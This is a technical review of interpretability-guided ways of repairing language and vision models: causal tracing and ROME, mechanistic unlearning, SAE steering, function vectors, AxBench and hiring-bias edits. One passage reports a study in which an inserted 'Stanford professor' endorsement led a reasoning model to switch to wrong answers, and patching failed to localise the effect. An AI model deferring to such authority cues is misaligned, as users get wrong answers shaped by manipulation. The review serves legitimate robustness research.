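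COAR-Edit needs less labelled data than many methods for improving performance on the worst group. It still used 20 training images from each group for Waterbirds and CelebA, so someone had to know which groups the classifier was failing on. SHIFT avoids this requirement by having a person judge the features, but that person must recognise what each feature represents, whereas COAR-Edit does not require anyone to understand the filters it removes.

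Shah and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing a component is probably not the most effective edit, and suggest using COAR to choose components to fine-tune instead. In language models, they tested only whether COAR predicts the effects of ablation, using GPT-2 (2019) and Phi-2 (2023). Their editing experiments were all on image classifiers, where the correct label is known and a single margin measures the error.

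## Does the diagnosis pick the best place to intervene?

In LLaVA, retraining the heads that Sandhu and colleagues had selected reduced invented objects far more than retraining random heads did, so a diagnosis can do better than chance. It is harder to show that the highest-scoring site is the best one, or that interventions work better at sites with higher scores. Much of the debate about this concerns stored facts, because researchers used causal tracing to choose where a well-known method edits them.

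### How ROME chose a layer

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022 to replace single facts in a language model. ROME treats an MLP block as a memory. The block's second matrix, $W$, receives a vector $k$ that stands for the subject and returns a vector that carries what the model has learned about it. ROME first finds a vector $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that it returns $v^*$ for $k$. Leaving out one refinement, the edit is

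$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives $Wk + (v^* - Wk) = v^*$, as intended. A vector at right angles to $k$ gives the same result as before, so the edit should not affect unrelated subjects. The vectors of real subjects overlap, so ROME also uses statistics from a large collection of text to limit the effect on other subjects.

One could apply this formula in any layer. To choose one, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores clean states to see which ones bring back the answer. Averaged over many facts, restoring states had the largest effect in the early-to-middle MLP blocks, at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers.

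Edits at layer 6 worked well, but this would confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts only if edits at other layers worked less well. Facts also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show, since tracing places many of them outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### Testing the choice one fact at a time

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing for individual facts:

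1. They selected 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false alternative.
2. They traced each fact through the MLP blocks, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token.
3. They used ROME to insert the false alternative at nine different layers, from the first to the last.
4. They checked whether edits worked better at layers where the fact had a larger tracing effect.

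They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that restoring the states brings back. In the earlier Colosseum example, the share is 0.5 out of 0.8, or 62.5%. With $p$ for the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ for its probability afterwards, the success of an edit is

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises "Athens" from 0.01 to 0.98 has a rewrite score of 0.98.

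If tracing identified good places to edit, tracing effects and rewrite scores would rise together. Their correlation was weakly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer and the tracing effect each explained.

| Predictor of edit success | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
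| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation.

The table makes tracing look worse than the experiment can establish. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation must come from the poor results there. The near-perfect scores elsewhere leave little variation for tracing to predict. They are still a problem for the original argument, because if ROME can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

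Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing would be more useful with other editing methods and tasks. They added MEMIT, which spreads ROME's update over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They thought inserting a false fact might have been the wrong task, so they devised four variants closer to what tracing does. The table uses the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

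| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Clean | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Bring back the model's output for the noised subject |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more probable |

Across all the problems and methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation, although this time the choice of layer alone explained only 58.5% on average and left much more to explain. That includes fact erasure, the problem closest to mitigating an error, even though knowing where a fact is stored should be especially useful for erasing it.

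The largest gain came in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained an additional 3%, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The gain is statistically significant and makes sense, because fact forcing starts from the same noised subject as tracing and tries to recover the same answer. But it has little practical value, since real prompts don't contain noised subjects. Even in this experiment, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

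The relationship was also nearly absent in GPT-2 XL (2019), on a second dataset, with paraphrased prompts, and with a version of localisation that sets states to zero. All of this evidence comes from short English statements and models of up to six billion parameters. The main experiment also replaced true answers with false ones, whereas a developer correcting an error would do the opposite.

Hase and colleagues still see some use for tracing. It helped show that the subject's last token is important, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. In their view, tracing shows which states carry a fact, but a developer editing the fact needs to know where a change will alter the answer.

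### Why a cause can be a poor site

A small example shows how these two questions can have different answers. Suppose two heads detect that a room is a kitchen, with signals of $a = 3.0$ and $b = 2.9$, and a later layer passes on the larger one multiplied by $g$, which is normally 1. The score of the wrong answer, "oven", is

$$s = g \cdot \max(a, b)$$

| Intervention | Score of "oven" |
|---|---|
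| None | 3.0 |
| Remove the first signal | 2.9 |
| Remove the second signal | 3.0 |
| Remove both signals | 0 |
| Halve the later layer's output | 1.5 |

Gradient times input assigns 3.0 to the first signal and zero to the second. Causal tracing also ranks the first signal highest, because restoring it alone brings back the full score. Both methods identify the signal the model used, yet removing it lowers the score by only 0.1. Halving the later layer's output lowers the score by 1.5, although that layer stores nothing about kitchens or ovens. The second signal doesn't change when the first is removed, as it would in self-repair.

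Greatly lowering the wrong answer's score may not correct the output. If the right answer has a score of 2.0 and passes through the same later layer, halving that layer's output lowers it to 1.0, and the wrong answer, "oven", still wins with 1.5. If the right answer reaches the output by another route, it keeps its score of 2.0 and wins. The developer therefore has to measure how the intervention changes both scores.

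Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. Layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so a strong edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They find this somewhat puzzling and leave the question open. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it should matter where information enters.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

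In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that a better kind of localisation can help. They rely on earlier research that divides factual recall into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLP blocks add information such as the athlete's sport to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

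Causal tracing and attribution patching both score components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues call them output tracing. They expected these methods to give higher scores to the extraction components. Editing those components might block the answer to one phrasing of a question about the sport but leave the information available to another, while editing the lookup stage should change the answer however the question is phrased.

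They searched for the lookup stage in three 2024 models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For sports, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's states at each layer. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they selected the MLP blocks in those layers.

CounterFact's answers are too varied for such classifiers, so the researchers used patching instead. They first patched each component's direct path to the output to find the extraction components. They then patched the paths from earlier MLP blocks to those components and took the blocks with the largest effects as the lookup blocks. When they edited 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected components containing 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLP blocks but only 9% of those in the lookup blocks. Causal tracing's selection was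 more balanced, with 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components, using a loss that rewards the new answers while preserving the model's knowledge of other facts and its performance on ordinary text. They compared tuning the lookup blocks with tuning components chosen by output tracing, randomly chosen components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model. The lookup, output-tracing and random sets contained the same number of parameters.

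The table gives the results of a related experiment on making models forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns show how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower is better. Higher is better in the last two columns. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Components trained | Original format (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Other athletes (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
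| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching removed the fact completely in the original format, but the model still chose basketball in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. On those questions, both forms of output tracing did worse than training the whole model with no localisation.

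The lookup blocks did best, beating causal tracing by about 74 percentage points on multiple choice but the whole model by only 8.6. The random components failed even in the original format, perhaps partly because Guo and colleagues trained them with settings tuned for causal tracing.

The evidence for editing the lookup blocks is stronger when the edit gives individual athletes a new sport. In tests with 16 and 64 athletes, editing these blocks made the new answer carry over to multiple-choice questions more often than editing any other choice of components, by more than 40 percentage points. When the edit instead changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally. On CounterFact, editing the lookup blocks was the most robust method on multiple-choice questions, but editing random components did better on paraphrases after a series of edits.

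Two further tests are less convincing. In the first, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. But according to an appendix, editing random components or the whole model was also "competitive" on this test, so the result is mainly evidence against causal tracing. In the second, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers after most edits, but much less often after edits to the lookup blocks. The researchers had chosen those blocks with the same kind of classifier, so this result was likely.

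These results are compatible with the GPT-J experiments. In the prompt format used for training, most of the edits to facts worked about equally well wherever Guo and colleagues made them. The site mattered when the format changed, and a developer who wants a lasting fix needs it to survive such changes. But finding the lookup blocks took manual work and a prior theory of how models recall facts. A developer trying to stop LLaVA from mentioning ovens that aren't in the image would first need a comparable theory of how it generates captions.

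### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

The difference between lookup and extraction has a counterpart in SAE features. People often choose a feature for steering by looking at the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that this can fail because input features, which respond to a concept in the text, are distinct from output features, which make the model write about it.

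To measure the difference, they translate a feature's direction into vocabulary words and keep the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest in the model's predictions. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

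$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without amplification. If amplifying a feature makes "hair" the most probable next token, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. Because the unamplified value is close to zero for a neutral prompt, one run per feature is enough.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was near zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount led the model to describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

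In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2024), features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both. An attribution that looks for features responding to the input may therefore lead a developer to features with little effect on what the model writes.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping the same number of random features made no significant difference. Selection also helped within the later layers alone, so the score does more than pick out the right layers.

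That test uses the same 20 tokens as the output score, so some agreement is likely. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, is more independent of the output score because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table gives the combined scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with higher scores being better.

| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
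|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting features improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own run on all features. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the scores AxBench reported. AxBench pairs each concept with a feature, so discarding a feature appears to remove its concept from the average. The output score predicts which features will steer well, but it doesn't supply a better feature for the concepts that drop out.

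These experiments amplified features, but correcting an error often means suppressing one, and input features can be the right ones to suppress. SHIFT improved the biography classifier largely by ablating features that recognised gendered words. This worked because the classifier took its input directly from the model's internal states. To stop a captioning model from writing "oven", a developer could adapt the output score by turning each candidate feature down and measuring how much the logit of "oven" changes.

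### Selecting many features by rank

Some steering methods use a hundred or more features together. They score each feature statistically, for example by the difference in its average activation between desired and undesired text, and keep the top $k$. This assumes that a higher score means a stronger effect. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this assumption on tasks involving knowledge conflicts, sentiment and toxic language, using four scoring methods on Gemma-2-2B (2024) and Llama-2-7B (2023).

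No method improved steadily as $k$ increased from 100 to 1,500. Success usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, which suggests that some of the added features did harm. Liu and colleagues also built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the 50 highest-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from roughly the next hundred. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. This is weak evidence against the ranking, because with 32 attempts a few sets could do better by chance even if the ranking were good on average.

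They offer a plausible reason why a ranking could miss useful features. An SAE may split one concept, such as insults, into several features with similar directions, and some of these may score poorly because they are less active in the examples. Their method therefore takes the highest-ranked features and adds the most similar ones from a larger pool. It multiplies each added feature's strength by its similarity to the closest high-ranked feature, so a strength of 2.0 and a similarity of 0.6 would give a strength of 1.2.

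Adding these neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring method. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points and averaged 1.4. The choice of scoring method could matter much more. On the sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, the success rate without neighbours ranged from 45.1% to 65.6% across scoring methods. So a developer should probably try several scoring methods on held-out examples before refining any one of them.

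### Whether patching and steering agree on a layer

A developer who steers with a direction from the residual stream has to choose a layer to intervene at. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared several ways of choosing that layer for function vectors. A function vector captures a task, such as giving a country's capital. It is computed by taking the average state for prompts that include worked examples of the task and subtracting the average state for prompts without examples. Adding this vector at one layer can make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt.

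The study covered 12 tasks and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For the patching test, Nadaf copied residual-stream states between two runs, one steered with a vector from the same prompt wording and the other with a vector from a different wording. Recovery peaked in layers 12 to 18 in base Llama, 24 to 32 in instruction-tuned Llama, 22 to 36 in Gemma and 14 to 22 in Mistral. According to the paper, these layers overlap substantially with the best layers for steering.

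Other figures in the paper conflict with this result, which would otherwise support causal localisation. Elsewhere, the paper reports that steering works best in layers 2 to 8. For capitals, the best layer averaged 6.5 in the base Llama model and 5.2 in the instruction-tuned one, far from where patching had its largest effects. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned model, the average was 13.8. The patching and steering tests are also not independent, because both runs used for patching already contain function vectors. The study is therefore weak evidence that patching finds the best layer to steer.

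Nadaf's study is more informative about another diagnosis, which looks for the layer where the right answer becomes readable. At each layer, Nadaf projected the unsteered model's residual stream onto the vocabulary and checked whether the answer's first token was among the top ten. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the answer first became readable at layer 24, about ten layers after the best steering layer, so a developer who intervened at layer 24 would have acted too late.

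In some cases steering worked even though the answer never became readable. Steering the base Llama model at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the answer was readable at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. The scoring may exaggerate this gap, because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while readability depended on the first token alone. The projection also misses some information, since a small neural network trained on the model's states could recover the answer in five of the ten cases where steering worked and the projection failed.

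The opposite case, in which a diagnosis finds the right answer inside the model but steering fails to bring it out, would be a more serious problem for a developer. This occurred in only three of the 72 combinations of model and task, all in Mistral. Two of them involved reversing the sentiment of a sentence, for which Nadaf measured readability by classifying the result as positive or negative. Guessing would be right about half the time, well above the study's 10% threshold, so the only clear example is spelling words backwards in the base model. Another steering method might succeed there.

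### When no small site can be found

All these methods assume there is a limited set of components to choose from. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an error for which seven patching tests failed to find such a set. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025) multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong option. The model chose that option on 112 of 398 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the sentence.

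Li and colleagues copied states from the run without the professor into the run with the professor. They defined $m$ as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the professor's answer, and measured what share of the fall in $m$ each patch reversed, limiting shares to between 0 and 1. To test whether a site was specific to the error, they subtracted the average share for control questions on which the professor had not changed the model's answer.

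Researchers scanned 33 affected questions and 33 controls and found sites where patching restored more in the affected questions. But when they patched the most promising sites together, it restored less in the affected questions than in the controls, and the same was true for questions not used to choose the sites. None of the seven tests established a larger effect on the affected questions than on the controls. Eftekharizadeh similarly failed to trace an expert's influence on the explanations of smaller models.

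The scores make this hard to interpret. Suppose that in a control question the professor lowers $m$ only from 4.0 to 3.9. A patch that raises it back to 4.0 reverses the whole fall, so the share is 1, even though $m$ has changed by only 0.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't read a negative difference as evidence of a weaker mechanism, because the size of the fall varies and the scores are limited to between 0 and 1.

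The scan also covered only six layers and the last 24 token positions. The professor's sentence comes before the question, so it was probably outside that range. By the time the model answered, its written reasoning may already have contained the wrong conclusion, leaving little to correct at the final positions. The failure could mean that many components carry the professor's influence, or that the tests were done in the wrong place.

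In either case, a developer should not intervene on the sites from the scan just because they scored highest. The developer could instead remove the professor's sentence from the input or train more of the model on examples in which an expert is wrong, neither of which requires a small internal site.

### Building the site into the model

Another approach is to design the model so that the concepts used to explain an output are also the controls for changing it. Steerling, a language model from 2026, follows this idea. In the simplest version of such a design, the last step computes the logit of each token $v$ from named concepts with activities $c_k$:

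$$z_v = b_v + \sum_k w_{vk}\,c_k$$

Concept $k$ contributes $w_{vk}c_k$ to the logit, and setting $c_k$ to zero lowers the logit by exactly that amount. If a concept for kitchen appliances has an activity of 2.0 and a weight of 0.8 for "oven", it contributes 1.6, so setting its activity to zero lowers the "oven" logit by 1.6. Contribution and leverage are the same at this step because no later layer rescales the result and no other concept changes in response.

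The guarantee covers only the step from the concepts to the next token. Switching off a concept changes the words that follow, and the model then computes new concept activities from those words. Information about kitchens could also enter through a concept with a different name, such as furniture. The concepts may be too broad to target only the error. If "refrigerator" depends on the same appliance concept as "oven", switching off that concept would make the caption less likely to mention a refrigerator that is in the photograph.

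## Comparison with black-box mitigation

Even at the best site in a model, an intervention may work less well than adding one line to the prompt. Testing this requires comparing the complete repair with the best black-box method, using the same data and the same amount of tuning for both. Papers often merge this pipeline comparison with a site comparison, which tests the same change at diagnosed sites and at random or default ones.

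Suppose a developer has 1,000 corrected captions for LLaVA and gets these invented results.

| Repair | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A new line in the prompt | 48% |
| Adapter on 32 random heads | 44% |
| Adapter on 32 diagnosed heads | 35% |
| Adapter on all heads | 30% |

The diagnosis found better heads than chance would, but the developer should still train all the heads. If a paper reported results only for the prompt and the diagnosed heads, the diagnosis would appear responsible for a gain of 13 percentage points, even though anyone with the captions could have done better without it. Conversely, a pipeline could beat ordinary fine-tuning even if its diagnosis were no better than chance, because changing only a few weights, whichever they are, may protect a model from overfitting to a small dataset.

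The methods being compared also have to use the same amount of computation. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) recommends giving each the same budget of tokens or time, because a method that can revise its answer gets chances that a single pass doesn't.

### What each alternative needs

Prompting requires only the ability to send text to the model. It takes no training data, though the developer needs some labelled cases to check that the prompt works. Its effects can vary between datasets. In one test that Huang describes, labelling the source of each passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, another collection of questions.

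Fine-tuning on corrected examples requires access to the weights or a provider that will train the model for its customers. The dataset can be small. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), the steering benchmark, used 72 example responses per concept for fine-tuning. LoRA reduces the memory needed for training, and the fine-tuned model takes about as much compute to run as the original.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) needs no training. The model predicts each word twice, once from the real photograph $v$ and once from a distorted copy $v'$. A word that stays probable without a clear view of the image probably comes from habit, so VCD subtracts part of the second prediction from the first. With $z$ for a word's logit, $x$ for the prompt and $\alpha$ for the strength, the new logit is

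$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z(w \mid v', x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and "oven" has a logit of 3.0 with the real photograph and 3.2 with the distorted one, while "sink" has 2.8 and 1.0. VCD changes the logits to 2.8 for "oven" and 4.6 for "sink", so the model writes "sink". But if the model has mistaken a cabinet for an oven, distorting the photograph might lower the logit for "oven" from 3.0 to 1.0. VCD would then raise it to 5.0 and make the error more likely. Huang describes the same risk in methods that compare predictions with and without a retrieved passage, which may strengthen a wrong date that appears in the passage.

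VCD requires access to the logits. *ONLY* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods of this kind take at least twice as long as ordinary decoding.

For spurious features, the main alternatives divide the data into groups, such as male and female nurses and professors. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest average loss. With $n_g$ for the size of group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one example, it solves

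$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Suppose female professors and male nurses make up 2% of the training data, and a model's average loss is 2.0 on them and 0.1 on everyone else. The overall average is 0.14. Ordinary training minimizes this average, so it gives little weight to the 2%. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, which here is the 2.0. It requires a group label for each training example and some examples from every group. It could not have helped with the biographies that SHIFT was tested on, because the training data contained no female professors or male nurses.

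Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using a small dataset in which the groups are balanced. A bird classifier may have learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds, and the last layer determines how much each affects the prediction. Retraining this layer takes little computation, but the rest of the network still represents the background. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that even when a method trains the whole network, high accuracy on the worst group doesn't prove that the network has stopped representing the spurious feature.

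| Method | Data | Access | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few test cases | Text | A longer prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Corrected examples | Weights | A training run |
| VCD | None | Logits | Two predictions per word |
| Group DRO | Group labels for the training set | Weights | A full training run |
| DFR | A small balanced set | Last layer and its inputs | Very little |

### Hiring decisions

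The best evidence for repairing a model internally rather than by prompting comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement on fairness.

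These instructions worked in a simple setting, but the gaps returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page. With these details, the models tended to favour Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

The internal repair finds a direction for race and another for gender by comparing average activations between groups in a separate, synthetic dataset. It then moves every state to the midpoint between the two groups. With $\mathbf{u}$ for the direction, scaled to length one, and $b$ for the midpoint along it, the change for one direction is

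$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

If the two groups average 1 and 3 along $\mathbf{u}$, then $b$ is 2, and the edit moves a state at 3.5 and a state at 0.5 both to 2. That direction then no longer gives later layers information about race. Setting the value to zero would also remove this information, but it badly damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials. The edit runs at every token and in every layer, so Karvonen and Marks used interpretability to choose the directions but not a layer.

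The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Gemma-2 is from 2024 and the other models are from 2025. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's description | With description and edit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
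| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

When the prompt included a description of General Motors and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the average race gaps were 2.5 to 5.7 points before the edit and at most 0.6 after it. The edit also helped when a college affiliation was the only sign of race, although the directions came from data with explicit signs. In Mistral, the gap went from 7.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 1.0 point in favour of White candidates.

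These averages make the repair look more precise than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but that is true only of the averages. With one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B's interview rate was still 5.4 points higher for women than for men.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the Meta setting, Gemma-3 12B's average interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The researchers attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but raising the rate for White candidates to the original rate for Black candidates would have added only about 5 points. The rate for Black candidates also rose, from about 59% to 67%, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general.

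This comparison of prompting alone with prompting plus the edit shows that the edit adds something the four instructions couldn't provide. Karvonen and Marks did not edit random directions as a control. They also did not fine-tune a model on balanced hiring decisions, which might have worked as well.

### Adding a concept to a model's writing

Prompting did much better in AxBench. The benchmark used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers across two instruction-tuned models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model had to work the concept into responses to ordinary instructions, and a language model judge scored the responses from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, adherence to the instruction, and fluency.

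The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, which penalises failure on any of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
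| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting has four scores, even though it doesn't act on a layer, because each layer came with its own concepts. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that learns small changes to internal states. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction that is used both to detect a concept and to produce it. Difference in means steers with the difference between the average activations on text that contains the concept and on text that doesn't.

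Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, while most other methods did not. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect steering to catch up with prompting as models grow.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept in labelled text. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 1 is perfect, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. As in Hase and colleagues' tests of causal tracing, good diagnosis did not lead to a better choice of where to intervene.

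The benchmark measures how well each method adds a concept on request, which instruction-tuned models are heavily trained to do. Correcting an error that persists despite an instruction is a different task, and prompting has by definition already failed at it.

### Replies to AxBench

Several later papers argue that Wu and colleagues used the wrong SAE features. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a high output score, SAEs became the best steering method at layer 31 of the 9B model, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. Even so, they scored about half as high as prompting had.

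*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by a related measure and raised the average score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.142 to 0.289. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to judge features by what activates them and what they make the steered model write. On Gemma-2-2B, this selection did 30.5% better than selection by the output score and 23.2% better than no selection, averaged over different numbers of retained features. Those figures imply that the output score did slightly worse than no selection, which is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' results on the larger model. All three papers provide site comparisons, since they keep the steering method fixed and vary how they select features.

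Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came closest to closing the gap. They matched SAE features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On Gemma-2-9B, the selected features scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench, although prompting still did better.

Steering and LoRA were tested on different concepts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen tested steering on concepts for which they had already found a good feature, while the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, and LoRA might have done so too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

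In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on a different task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than a linear probe trained directly on the activations, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. This is evidence against SAEs more than against using a model's internals, because the linear probe uses them too. It is also weak evidence about mitigation, since the task involved only detection.

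### Captions and classifiers

In captioning, some internal methods beat contrastive decoding. *ONLY* uses attention heads inside the model instead of VCD's distorted photograph. Within one layer, it keeps the heads whose attention is more spread out over the text relative to the image, and uses them to produce a prediction that relies heavily on text. If this prediction differs enough from the ordinary one, the method subtracts it, much as VCD does. Otherwise it adds the two.

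Wan and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all from 2023. They report beating the best existing method by 3.14% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, and by 1.6% on CHAIR. Their method takes 1.07 times as long as ordinary decoding. The competing methods they list, including VCD, also intervene without retraining the model, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning would have done better. In Sandhu and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, the trained repair also beat VCD, but it had learned from caption pairs that VCD didn't use.

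For image classifiers, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares explanation-based correction with Group DRO and DFR. Two of the explanation-based methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, are forms of class artifact compensation (ClArC). According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), ClArC methods first detect a confounder, such as a watermark that appears mostly in one class. P-ClArC then removes the confounder by projection, while RR-ClArC discourages the model from relying on it during training. A third explanation-based method, CFKD, generates counterexamples aimed at the current model's mistakes and uses feedback on them to improve the training data.

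Group DRO usually beat DFR, but RR-ClArC and CFKD improved both average accuracy across groups and accuracy on the worst group much more. On one synthetic dataset, the classifier originally got nearly all the examples from the smallest groups wrong, and Group DRO corrected only about half of them.

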